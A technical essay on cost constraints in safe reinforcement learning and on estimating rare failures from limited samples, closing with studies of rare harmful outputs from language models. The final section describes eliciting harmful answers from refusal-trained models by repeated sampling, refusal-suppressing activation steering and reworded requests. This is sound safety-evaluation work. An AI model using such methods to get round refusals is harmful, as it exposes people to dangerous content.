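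The other response is to guarantee safety only against a restricted set of disturbances. Sootla and colleagues adapted Sauté RL's budget variable from a 2005 control theory paper by Daryin and Kurzhanski, who assumed that disturbances stay within known bounds. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) argues that such bounds are uncommon in practice and make controllers overly cautious. It argues for limits on probability in systems that estimate their own position from noisy sensors, where errors may have no maximum.

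The two replies are more similar than they seem. A disturbance can always fall outside the assumed set, so the "hard" limit is in effect a chance constraint whose δ depends on the chosen bound. Suppose a robot's sideways slip at each step is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5 cm, and the designer assumes that it never exceeds 20 cm. The controller can guarantee safety under that assumption, but about 6% of 1,000-step episodes contain a larger slip. Assuming a maximum of 30 cm reduces this to about two episodes in a million, but the robot has to stay 10 cm further from every shelf.

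Designers can do better when they know exactly how costs arise. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* describes a 2025 method that uses the remaining budget to block unsafe actions and still achieves the best return the constraint allows. The method requires known safety dynamics, which an agent can't get from experience alone because no finite number of safe trips can show that a crash is impossible.

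## How large a rare loss each limit allows

Suppose a policy causes a loss of L with a small probability p and no loss otherwise. Each constraint determines how large L can be before the policy breaks its limit, and the allowed sizes differ more as p shrinks.

### The permitted loss

- An average limit allows L up to d/p, because the average cost is p·L.
- A chance limit allows any L if p is at most δ. If p is above δ, L can be at most d.
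- A CVaR limit allows L up to βd/p if p is at most β, by the same calculation as in the route example. If p is above β, the worst episodes are all losses and L can be at most d.
- A limit on entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) allows L up to d/q, where q is the highest probability that the imaginary opponent of the previous section can give the loss. For p below β, q solves q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = ln(1/β). For p at or above β, q is 1.
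- An almost-sure limit allows L up to d, however small p is.

With d = 25 and β = δ = 5%, the largest permitted losses are:

| Probability of the loss | Average | Chance | CVaR | EVaR | Almost sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,500 | any | 125 | 33 | 25 |
| 0.1% | 25,000 | any | 1,250 | 47 | 25 |
| One in a million | 25 million | any | 1.25 million | 97 | 25 |

The largest loss allowed under the CVaR limit is always a twentieth of that allowed under the average limit, because a CVaR limit works like an average limit 1/β times tighter for losses this rare. Each time the loss becomes ten times rarer, both limits let it grow tenfold, so the expected harm p·L stays at 25 under the average limit and at 1.25 under CVaR. The loss allowed under EVaR grows roughly with the logarithm of 1/p and is about 205 at a probability of one in a trillion.

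Keeping p·L constant makes sense for a company that runs a million episodes a day and can absorb a loss of 25 million about once a day. A single warehouse might not survive one such loss, or even a loss of 1.25 million, which the CVaR limit allows.

A smaller tail fraction β extends the protection to rarer losses, but losses rarer than β can still be large. With β = 0.1%, a CVaR limit of 25 allows a loss of up to 25 at a probability of 0.1%, and up to 25,000 at a probability of one in a million. To rule out losses above 25 at one in a million, the designer has to set β to one in a million, and then only the worst one in a million episodes count toward the limit.

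### Ordinary costs use up part of the allowance

Real agents usually have some cost in ordinary episodes too. If every episode without the loss costs b, with b below d, the permitted losses become

average: L ≤ b + (d − b)/p, and CVaR: L ≤ b + β(d − b)/p for p up to β.

Suppose the warehouse robot scrapes shelves for 20 steps in an ordinary episode and has a serious accident in 0.1% of episodes. The average limit of 25 then allows an accident to cost 5,020, compared with 25,000 if the robot never scraped shelves in ordinary episodes. The CVaR limit allows 270, compared with 1,250. If the robot scrapes for 25 steps, neither limit allows an accident to cost more than 25. The allowance left for rare losses therefore depends on what the agent gains from frequent small ones.

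*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* tests a case like this. An agent in a grid maze can reach its goal by a short path or a long one. The short path costs 2, or 20 if a guard is there, which the agent can't see in advance. The long path always costs 4. The limit is 5, and the tail fraction is 5%. If the guard appears 15% of the time, the expected-cost limit allows a loss of up to 22 on the short path, so 20 is acceptable. The CVaR limit allows only 5, because the worst 5% of outcomes on that path all involve the guard. If the guard appeared less than about 0.8% of the time, the CVaR limit would allow the short path too.

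In ten training runs per setting, agents with an average limit always took the short path. Agents trained with WCSAC, which limits CVaR, learned the long path in 60% of runs when the guard appeared 15% of the time, and in 30% when it appeared 10% of the time. In the other runs they took neither path, which the paper attributes to overcautious exploration. Its own method, ORAC, explores more optimistically and learned the long path in 100% and 80% of runs, respectively.

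### Which limits imply which

If all the limits use the same d, and δ equals β, the constraints form a chain:

almost sure → EVaR → CVaR → both chance and average.

If C never exceeds d, then E[e^{θC}] is at most e^{θd}, so EVaR is at most d + ln(1/β)/θ for every θ > 0. This bound approaches d as θ grows, so the EVaR limit holds. The CVaR limit then holds too, because EVaR is never below CVaR, as the previous section explained. An earlier section showed that the CVaR limit implies the chance constraint. The CVaR limit also implies the average limit, because the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes is at least the average cost of all episodes.

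None of these implications holds in reverse. In the examples below, d is 25, β and δ are 5%, and the cost is zero except where stated:

| Cost | Average | Episodes over 25 | CVaR | EVaR | Limits broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in 10% of episodes | 10 | 10% | 100 | 100 | All but the average |
| 1,000 in 5% | 50 | 5% | 1,000 | 1,000 | All but the chance limit |
| 1,000 in 2% | 20 | 2% | 400 | 866 | CVaR, EVaR, almost sure |
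| 1,000 in 0.1% | 1 | 0.1% | 20 | 534 | EVaR, almost sure |
| 30 in 1% | 0.3 | 1% | 6 | 23 | Almost sure |

The example with a cost of 100 comes from *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026). The policy that loses 1,000 in 2% of episodes meets both the average limit and the chance limit, so imposing both doesn't enforce a CVaR limit. Kim and Oh describe a similar problem with bell-shaped cost distributions, where two policies have the same average cost but one has a wider spread. With an average of 20 and standard deviations of 2 and 10, the policies have CVaRs of about 24 and 41, so only the first meets a CVaR limit of 25.

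When costs are never negative, a tight enough average limit also enforces a given CVaR limit. The worst fraction β of episodes contributes β·CVaR to the average, and the other episodes can't lower it, so CVaR is at most the average divided by β. With β = 0.05, an average limit of 1.25 guarantees a CVaR of at most 25, whereas a CVaR limit of 25 guarantees only that the average is at most 25. The bound on CVaR can fail if the agent can earn credits against its cost. For example, a cost of −100 in half of episodes and 100 in the other half has an average of 0 and a CVaR of 100.

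However, the tighter average limit also rules out policies that the CVaR limit allows. Always taking the route along the shelf, which has a constant cost of 25, meets the CVaR limit, but an average limit of 1.25 would allow that route in only 5% of episodes.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compare seven kinds of limit in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and also assume non-negative costs. As in Sauté RL, an episode's total cost then ends within its limit exactly when the running total has stayed within that limit at every step. They use this to rewrite a limit on the average total as limits on the average cost at each step, and conclude that the per-step form is at least as general.

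However, the step limits in their proof equal the average budget that the policy itself has left, so they change with the policy. Fixed step limits wouldn't work. Suppose an episode has two steps and a total limit of 25. One policy spends all 25 on the first step and another spends it all on the second. Step limits that allow both policies must be at least 25 each, so they also allow a policy that spends 25 on each step, or 50 in total.

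### Comparing limits that give the same reward

So far every limit has used the same number, 25. Wachi and colleagues observe that almost-sure limits usually make agents safer but lower their reward. If a limit lowers reward too much, designers are likely to loosen it until the agent does its job. In that case, comparing limits that lead to the same reward is fairer.

In the route example, a CVaR limit of 25 lets the robot take the fast route in 2.5% of episodes, for an average reward of 10.1 and one crash in 800 episodes. An average limit of 1.25, a chance limit with δ = 0.125% or an EVaR limit of 551 leads to the same policy. (No almost-sure limit does, because it either bans the fast route or allows it every time.) The limits still differ in the other losses they allow:

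| Probability of the loss | Average limit 1.25 | CVaR limit 25 | EVaR limit 551 | Chance limit, δ = 0.125% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.5 | 25 | 551 | 25 |
| 1% | 125 | 125 | about 720 | 25 |
| One in 800 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | any |
| One in a million | 1.25 million | 1.25 million | about 2,100 | any |

The order of strictness now depends on the loss's probability. EVaR is the strictest limit for losses rarer than the crash and the most lenient for more common ones. The average limit is the strictest at a probability of 10%. So if two agents earn the same reward under different limits, a designer can't tell which is safer without knowing which losses the environment contains.

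### Costs in the tail for Sauté RL

Sootla and colleagues measured the tails of several trained agents. In Car Goal and Point Goal, a robot starts at a random place and has to reach a goal near a hazard, with a cost for each step it spends in the hazard. In Reacher, a robot arm has to avoid an unsafe region. The table gives the average cost, then the costs that 10% and 1% of episodes exceed (the 90% and 99% quantiles):

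| Method | Limit on | Car Goal | Point Goal | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | nothing | 19.88 / 52 / 68 | 16.18 / 52 / 55 | 18.15 / 19.1 / 19.4 |
| CPO | average | 16.75 / 53 / 73 | 17.92 / 52 / 58 | 9.95 / 11.7 / 13.2 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | average | 16.65 / 51 / 64 | 19.21 / 52 / 55 | 6.44 / 12.4 / 14.9 |
| PID Lagrangian | average | 13.72 / 48 / 83 | 18.24 / 52 / 60 | 5.68 / 10.0 / 10.9 |
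| CVaR Lagrangian | worst 1% | 1.02 / 0 / 39 | 0.93 / 0 / 33 | 7.81 / 13.9 / 17.4 |
| Sauté TRPO | every episode | 0.22 / 0 / 0 | 0.19 / 0 / 0 | 4.51 / 8.8 / 9.1 |

These figures come from training data, not from separate tests of the finished policies. Sootla and colleagues did this to match Stooke and colleagues' evaluation of the PID method. The CVaR method uses α = 0.01. Under the formula in the main text, this would mean averaging the worst 99% of episodes, but the algorithm in the appendix averages the worst 1%. The 1% reading also fits the paper's description of the method as an approximation to an almost-sure limit.

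The limit on average cost was 10 for Reacher and 20 for Point Goal. In the Safety Gym tasks, Sootla and colleagues set it to the average cost of unconstrained TRPO, so it was probably also about 20 for Car Goal. Agents in these two tasks therefore had to reduce their average cost little or not at all, and it isn't surprising that their cost tails were much the same as those of unconstrained agents. The comparison is weak evidence about how well Lagrangian methods reduce cost, but it shows that an agent can meet an average limit of 20 while a tenth of its episodes cost about 50 or more.

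The CVaR method exceeded its own limit in both tasks. If 1% of episodes in Car Goal cost more than 39, the worst 1% averaged at least 39, nearly twice the limit. With a tail fraction of 10%, the same agent would have met the limit. At least 90% of its episodes cost nothing, so the average of the worst 10% is the mean cost of 1.02 divided by 0.1, or about 10.

If the limit was 20, the same arithmetic shows that Sauté TRPO exceeded it in some Car Goal episodes. At least 99% of its episodes there had zero cost, so the worst 1% account for the whole average of 0.22 and had a mean cost of about 22. In Point Goal, the worst 1% averaged about 19. Sootla and colleagues mention a few violations in the Safety Gym tasks. The constraints reduced reward only a little. In Car Goal, Sauté TRPO scored 2.81 and the CVaR method 2.72, compared with 2.96 for unconstrained TRPO, and the scores varied by about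 0.5 or more.

Reacher is the better test of average limits, because the unconstrained agent's average cost was well above 10. All three methods with an average limit met it, but in the worst 1% of episodes their costs exceeded the limit by at least 9% to 49%, depending on the method. The CVaR method had the worst tail costs of the constrained agents. Sootla and colleagues report that none of the Lagrangian methods converged on this task.

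Sootla and colleagues fixed the hazard's position in the Safety Gym tasks to avoid tasks with no safe solution. The small loss of reward from enforcing safety in their results may depend on this choice.

### Newer comparisons

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* also compares limits in Safety-Gymnasium, with a limit of 10, shorter episodes of 400 steps and ten training runs per method. When the Point robot had to reach goals, the results were:

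| Agent | Limit on | Reward | Average cost | Worst 50% | Worst 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | average | 35.1 | 15.5 | 25.4 | 31.0 |
| WCSAC | worst 50% | 33.8 | 5.0 | 8.7 | 11.9 |
| WCSAC | worst 25% | 32.1 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 10.6 |

SAC-Lagrangian exceeded its limit, so the table doesn't show what a well-enforced average limit would achieve. The WCSAC agents behaved roughly like agents with tighter average limits. A limit of 10 on the mean cost of the worst 50% of episodes implies an overall average of 5 if all the cost falls in those episodes, and the agent's average was 5.0. For the worst 25%, the same calculation gives 2.5, but the agent's average was 3.9, so some of its cost fell outside the worst quarter.

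The choice of limit matters less when costs build up from many small amounts. In the paper's building-energy task, where the agent has to keep rooms comfortable through random power cuts, the average limit led to an average cost of 773 and a worst-5% average of 861, only 11% higher. Switching to a CVaR limit brought the worst-5% average below the limit of 720 but reduced the reward from −606 to −1,418 with WCSAC and −1,299 with ORAC. Part of that loss arises because the agent with the average limit had exceeded its limit.

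Tetteh and Fleming measured the cost of the worst 10% of episodes for five methods that limit average cost. They tested each final policy on 100 new episodes of Safety-Gymnasium, with a limit of 25. On three navigation tasks, the worst 10% averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of these agents also had average costs far above 25, so their tails mainly reflect poor enforcement of the limit. When the Point robot had to reach goals, CPO stayed within the limit on average, at 19, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139 and accounted for nearly three quarters of its total cost. Its return was only 2.9, compared with about 25 for the best methods.

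The paper's clearest example is a box-pushing task, where its own method, OQ-SAC, had an average cost of 20 and an average of 204 over the worst 10% of episodes. When costs are non-negative, the worst-10% average can be at most 10 times the overall average, so the small excess here must be rounding. Nearly all the cost therefore fell in the worst tenth of episodes, which is as concentrated as an average limit allows at this tail fraction. However, the agent earned almost no reward on this task.

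Tetteh and Fleming also tried stricter limits in crowded navigation tasks, with 38 training runs across four kinds of method. One kind showed the agent its remaining budget, as Sauté RL does, and two others used CVaR. As the penalties grew, the return fell toward zero while the worst 10% of costs stayed above about 130. None of the 16 constrained agents they tested on reaching goals kept its tail cost within the limit. They suggest that the hazards may lie where the robot has to go. Their layouts were random, unlike those of Sootla and colleagues, which may explain some of the difference. Most of these results come from a single run per setting, so they may also reflect how hard the methods are to train.

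A smaller test varied the number of hazards. With one hazard, 90% of episodes were within the limit and the worst 10% averaged 41. With two hazards, 94% were within the limit, but the worst 10% averaged 116. The agent with two hazards is therefore safer under a chance constraint but less safe under a CVaR constraint. Each agent comes from one training run.

On running tasks, agents could meet a tail limit and still perform well. OQ-SAC kept the average of its worst 10% of costs within 25 in every run on three of four tasks. *BCPPO* (2026) notes that average limits can improve the tail indirectly. Tetteh and Fleming found this too when they trained SAC-Lagrangian with average limits below the 25 they tested against. A limit of 10 on one task and 5 on another was enough to bring the average of the worst 10% within 25. Guaranteeing this for every possible distribution of costs would require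 an average of at most 2.5.

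## Estimating rare, severe costs from few samples

A limit applies to a policy's true average cost, violation probability or CVaR, but a training method can only estimate these from the episodes it has run. A batch of 30,000 steps in Safety Gym contains 30 episodes, so an estimate of CVaR with β = 5% depends on the worst one or two.

An earlier section showed that a small batch often contains no crash, so its measured cost is too low and the penalty falls. Estimates of CVaR have the same problem. For the robot that takes the fast route half the time and crashes once in 40 episodes, with a true average cost of 25 and a true CVaR of 500, batches of 30 episodes give:

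| Crashes in the batch | Share of batches | Estimated average cost | Estimated CVaR (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 0 | 0 |
| One | 36% | 33 | 667 |
| Two or more | 17% | 67 or more | 1,000 |

Over many batches, the estimates of the average cost average out to the true value of 25, but the CVaR estimates average only about 412, well below the true 500. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula takes the minimum over ν, and each estimate uses the ν that gives the lowest total for its own batch, so it tends to be too low. Chow and colleagues avoid this bias by holding ν fixed while they run a batch. The estimate is then right on average for the formula's value at that ν, which is higher than the true CVaR if ν is wrong.

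A robot that crashes in one of every 800 episodes just meets a CVaR limit of 25. Yet 96% of batches contain no crash and give an estimated CVaR of 0. Nearly all the others give 667, about 27 times the limit, so training relies on estimates that almost always indicate either no risk or a large violation.

### The rule of three

Running more episodes helps, and it is easy to work out how many a designer needs. If a policy crashes with probability q, the chance of n episodes without a crash is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

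n·ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small q, ln(1 − q) is about −q, so q is about 3/n. After n episodes without a crash, the designer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the crash rate is at most 3/n. This means that a policy with a higher crash rate would pass the test less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the policy is safe with 95% probability, because that probability also depends on how likely the policy was to be safe before the test.

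Thirty clean episodes therefore support only a crash rate of at most about 10%. Supporting one crash in 40 takes about 120 clean episodes, and supporting one in 800 takes about 2,400. With a limit of 25 on each summary and δ = β = 5%, the number depends on what a crash costs:

| Cost of a crash | Chance limit | Average limit | CVaR limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60 | 120 | 2,400 |
| 10,000 | 60 | 1,200 | 24,000 |
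| 1,000,000 | 60 | 120,000 | 2.4 million |

The chance limit takes the fewest trips to check because it doesn't depend on how severe a crash is. A warehouse with 100 trips a day would take about 66 years to complete 2.4 million trips. No test, however long, could check an EVaR limit of 25.

A robot that meets the limit can still fail the 2,400-episode test, which allows no crashes. If its crash rate is exactly at the limit, one in 800 episodes, it would fail 95% of the time. To pass nine times out of ten, it would have to crash only about once in 23,000 episodes, a rate almost 30 times lower than the limit. The designer could allow one crash, but the test would then need about 3,800 episodes.

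The rule also assumes that all the episodes come from one policy. During training the policy changes after every batch, so earlier batches are only weak evidence about the current policy. Running 2,400 episodes of 1,000 steps with a fixed policy would take 2.4 million steps, about a quarter of the number Ray and colleagues used to train each Point or Car agent.

### When costs can take many values

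The rule of three gives a bound on CVaR here only because every episode costs either 0 or 1,000. For costs that can take any value up to a maximum b, the designer needs a concentration inequality, which bounds how far an estimate is likely to be from the true value.

One such bound follows from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. With 95% confidence, the true share of episodes above any given cost exceeds the observed share by at most

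ε = √(ln 20 / 2n).

In the worst case that this permits, an additional fraction ε of episodes has the highest possible cost. If ε is less than β, then

CVaR ≤ [ε·b + (β − ε)·(average of the worst observed fraction β − ε)] / β.

With b = 1,000 and 2,400 clean episodes, ε is 2.5% and the bound is 500, whereas the rule of three gives a bound of 25. With fewer than 600 episodes, ε is above β = 5% and the bound is b, so the designer learns nothing from the test. For β = 1%, this happens with fewer than 15,000 episodes.

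In 2019, Philip Thomas and Erik Learned-Miller published an upper bound on CVaR computed from samples. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) still calls their bounds state of the art, and derives them as a special case of bounding one variable's CVaR by that of another with a similar distribution. According to *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020), the uncertainty in their bound grows like 1/β as β shrinks, while the uncertainty in an older bound by Brown grows only like 1/√β. However, Brown's bound requires a continuous distribution, so it doesn't apply to a robot whose episodes cost either 0 or 1,000.

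*PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) achieves the better dependence on β without that requirement. For costs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the main part of its error is the larger of

√(12·CVaR·k / 5βn) and 3k/βn,

where k is about 3.7 for 95% confidence. The product βn is the number of episodes in the tail, so dividing β by 100 means running 100 times as many episodes. For the warehouse robot, 2,400 clean episodes give a bound of about 107.

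The number of clean episodes that would support a CVaR of at most 25 differs enormously between these methods:

| Method | β = 5% | β = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three (costs are only 0 or 1,000) | 2,400 | 12,000 |
| Bound with error 1/√(βn) | 9,500 | 47,000 |
| DKW bound | 960,000 | 24 million |

All three need a maximum cost, and doing without one requires some other assumption. Suppose a designer has run n episodes and seen only small costs. An accident with probability 1/(100n) per episode would be missing from the sample about 99% of the time. The accident could cost a million or a trillion, and the true CVaR would rise with that cost while the data stayed the same, so the data alone cannot give an upper bound on the CVaR.

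*Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) does not require a maximum cost, but it assumes that the probability of large costs falls off quickly. Whether it does is a large part of what a designer worried about rare disasters needs to find out.

According to Thomas's correction, the upper bound in the 2019 paper depends on the largest possible cost but not on the smallest. The paper had stated that the bound did not depend on the largest cost and therefore did well when large costs were possible but rare.

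### Choosing the policy that looks safe

The bounds so far apply to a policy chosen before the test. But designers usually test many policies and keep the best one that passes, which favors policies whose cost the test has underestimated.

Suppose a designer has 20 candidate policies for the warehouse robot. Ten take the fast route every time, so their average reward is 14 and their average cost is 50. The other ten take it in 20% of episodes, so their average reward is 10.8 and their average cost is 10. The designer tests each policy on 30 episodes, discards any whose estimated cost is above 25, and picks the one with the highest reward from the rest.

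One crash in 30 episodes raises the estimated cost to 33, which is over the limit, so a candidate passes only if it never crashes. Each unsafe candidate has a 21% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of the ten passes is 91%. The designer then picks an unsafe policy with an estimated cost of zero, because it earns more reward. This happens even though every estimate is unbiased and the test rejects most unsafe candidates.

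Longer tests reduce the problem slowly. With 300 test episodes per candidate, an unsafe candidate passes 1.6% of the time, but the chance that at least one passes is still 15% among ten unsafe candidates and 80% among a hundred.

If the number of candidates is known in advance, the designer can divide the permitted 5% error among them. For ten candidates, the 3 in the rule of three becomes ln 200, or about 5.3, so supporting a bound of one crash in 800 episodes takes about 4,200 clean episodes per candidate instead of 2,400. This is harder to apply in reinforcement learning, where every update chooses among a huge number of possible policies. After a batch without crashes, the fast route appears to have no crash risk, and the update favors it.

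A simpler remedy is to test the final policy on new episodes that were not used to choose it. Each set of episodes can serve this purpose only once. If the policy fails and the designer adjusts the training and tests again on the same episodes, those episodes have become part of the selection.

### Making rare failures common

Some methods save episodes by concentrating on the conditions in which failures happen. Importance sampling draws from an altered distribution q in which failures are common, then corrects for the alteration:

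P(failure) = E_q[ (p(x)/q(x))·1{failure in x} ],

where p is the real distribution and x is an episode.

Suppose the designer knows from the warehouse schedule that a forklift is in the aisle on 1% of trips, but doesn't know how often the robot hits it. On average, the robot hits the forklift in one encounter out of eight, or on one trip in 800. If the designer simulates only trips with a forklift, each crash counts as 0.01 crashes, because only 1% of real trips have a forklift. A hundred such runs estimate the crash rate about as precisely as 11,400 ordinary trips.

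The estimate is too low if the altered distribution leaves out some kinds of crash. If the robot can also skid into a shelf in an empty aisle, a simulation with a forklift in every run never produces those crashes, and more runs only make the low estimate look more certain. Putting a forklift in only half of the runs, and counting each empty-aisle run almost double, fixes this in principle. But if skids are rare, a test of a few hundred runs will still miss them. The correction also relies on the schedule, which puts forklifts on 1% of trips. If they are really there on 3% of trips, the estimate is a third of what it should be.

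Adaptive multilevel splitting estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. For a crash with a forklift, it multiplies the chance of coming within 2 m (1 in 10), then within 50 cm (1 in 10 of those), then of touching it (1 in 8 of those). At each stage, it runs a set of simulations, keeps the ones that came closest to a crash, and starts new runs from them. Each stage needs only a modest number of runs, but the method depends on a score that measures closeness to failure. When a forklift comes around a blind corner, there are no near misses from which to start new runs.

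A designer can also train a model to predict which situations lead to failure and test mostly in those. Uesato and colleagues (2018) did early work on detecting rare failures in autonomous driving. Suppose a predictor flags 1% of warehouse layouts and these contain 90% of the crashes. The crash rate in flagged layouts is then about 11%, so 100 tests there will almost certainly produce a crash, while 100 ordinary tests would produce one about 12% of the time.

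Testing the layouts that a failure predictor flags is a very good way to show that a policy is unsafe, but it is much less useful for showing that one is safe, because the predictor may have missed a kind of failure. To support the claim that the crash rate is low in the unflagged 99% of layouts, the designer still needs thousands of crash-free episodes from those layouts.

### Extrapolating from milder episodes

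Extreme value theory uses moderately bad episodes to estimate how often much worse ones occur. For a wide range of distributions, costs above a high threshold u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(C > u + x, given C > u) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale of the excess and ξ sets the shape of the tail. If ξ is negative, costs have a maximum. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, and if ξ is positive, the probability of a large cost falls only as a power of its size. At ξ = 1 or above, the CVaR is infinite.

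Suppose 50 of 1,000 test episodes cost more than 25, with σ = 10. The cost that the policy exceeds once in a million episodes depends heavily on ξ:

| Shape ξ | Cost exceeded once in a million episodes |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 69 |
| 0 | 133 |
| 0.2 | 410 |
| 0.5 | about 4,500 |

With 50 episodes above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about 0.14. A designer whose best estimate is 0 can't rule out −0.2 or 0.2, which put the one-in-a-million cost at 69 and 410 respectively.

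The method also assumes that the worst episodes are more extreme versions of bad ones already seen. That may be reasonable for a motor that sometimes runs hot. But in the warehouse, the moderately bad episodes are scrapes along a shelf, and data on scrapes, however plentiful, can't predict how severe a forklift collision would be.

### Rare outputs of language models

Researchers have recently applied all of these ideas to language models, where a failure might be a single harmful answer and the limit on its probability is in effect a chance constraint. Testing a language model costs less than testing a robot, but a deployed model also handles far more cases. A model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, produces one harmful answer a day on average.

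Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimation methods on rare events whose true frequencies they had already measured. Each event was a particular token (a word or piece of a word) being a model's top prediction. They used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or scrambled Python code. They ran each model on 4.3 billion random inputs to measure the frequencies, and chose 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method then had only 65,536 runs of the model. In that many runs, ordinary sampling would usually miss a given token and estimate its probability as zero, and it would almost always give that same estimate whether the probability was 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

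They compared two approaches:

- Importance sampling changes the input text to favor the target token. One version adjusts each position in the text separately, and the other changes one token at a time in a guided random walk.
- Activation extrapolation looks at the model's internal numbers instead of searching for inputs. The main version, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits the activations from each run into two parts and recombines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones, on the assumption that the two parts are independent. A simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the top score.

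Both kinds of importance sampling did best, followed by QLD. The Gaussian estimate was barely better than guessing the same constant for every token, which is another reason to distrust Gaussian formulas for rare events.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in QLD because importance sampling has to find an input that causes the failure, which can be impossible. For example, if a model computes a cryptographic hash, nobody can find an input that yields a given output, but that output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. They acknowledge that single tokens are an unrealistic target, since a developer could block them.

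Their ranking depends on how they scored the methods. Their measure, the Itakura–Saito loss, is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to tokens whose true probabilities they knew. A developer wouldn't know those probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared the raw estimates on the same models and inputs, using a score that stays finite at zero. Importance sampling's estimates often collapsed to zero for the rarest tokens. QLD overestimated, most of all for the rarest tokens, because the two parts of the activations are uncorrelated but not independent.

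They also tried multilevel splitting on the model's activations, using the gap between the target token's logit and the highest other logit to measure how close a sample was to producing the target. Under a loss that penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting beat every other method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. Under a loss that penalized underestimates much more, QLD beat splitting. The Itakura–Saito loss is asymmetric in this way, at 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high.

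When enforcing a limit, underestimating is more dangerous than overestimating, so a method that reliably overestimates can be useful. Splitting was less biased, but its estimates varied more from token to token, and some were far too low, especially on hexadecimal text. Parulekar and Liu attribute these underestimates to the distribution they had fitted to the activations, which had the wrong tail, so estimating a rare event still depended on an assumption about the tail.

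### The same question, asked ten thousand times

Language models usually choose their words at random, so a model can answer the same question harmlessly many times and then harmfully. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer, and 74% harmfully at least once when it gave 10,000 random answers to each. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

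To avoid sampling 10,000 times, they built an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its internal activations that makes it less likely to refuse. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful one by the original model's probability of giving it, divided by the unsafe version's. Unlike the warehouse designer, they could calculate these weights exactly, because a language model assigns a known probability to every answer. Answers the original would almost never give get almost no weight, so they kept the two versions similar by blending them or by letting the original take over after the first few words.

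The method's estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison leaves out requests for which the 10,000 samples contained no harmful answer, so it tests the method only down to probabilities of about 10⁻⁴. Some reported estimates are far lower, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹², and nothing confirms them. By the rule of three, 10,000 samples with no harmful answer are consistent with a true probability as high as 3 × 10⁻⁴. If the original model can be harmful in a way that the unsafe version rarely is, the estimate will be too low but look precise. The method also needs access to the model's weights and relies on another model to judge which answers are harmful.

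Angell and colleagues then had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 19% with the most harmful rewording. Picking the highest of 25 estimates favors overestimates, the opposite of the selection problem above, but ordinary sampling confirmed that such rewordings produce harmful answers quickly.

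### Forecasting from a small test to a large release

A developer who has tested 1,000 queries may want to know about the worst of 100,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. They then extrapolate the highest of these probabilities using extreme value theory, in three steps:

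1. Convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p).
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line to them against the logarithm of how rare they are.
3. Extend the line to the size of the release.

A straight line here means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has p = 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴, so −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, two thirds of its value. The forecast for the worst in 100,000 is then p = 1.7%. If the test had found p = 10⁻⁵ for the worst in 1,000, the forecast would be 0.03%, about 50 times lower. Ten data points leave the slope uncertain, and Jones and colleagues say their forecasts are sensitive to the particular test set.

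They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other wordings of the same information. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a method that fits a log-normal curve to all the data. If the 72% and the 1.7 average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

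The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Overestimating is the better error, but a developer who relied on the forecast as a ceiling would still have been wrong a third of the time. In a smaller, more realistic test that sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would succeed more often than not.

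These forecasts all assume that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may find new uses for it. Such shifts could matter a great deal, since a change of phrasing alone raised one estimated probability about 200,000-fold in the rewording experiment.

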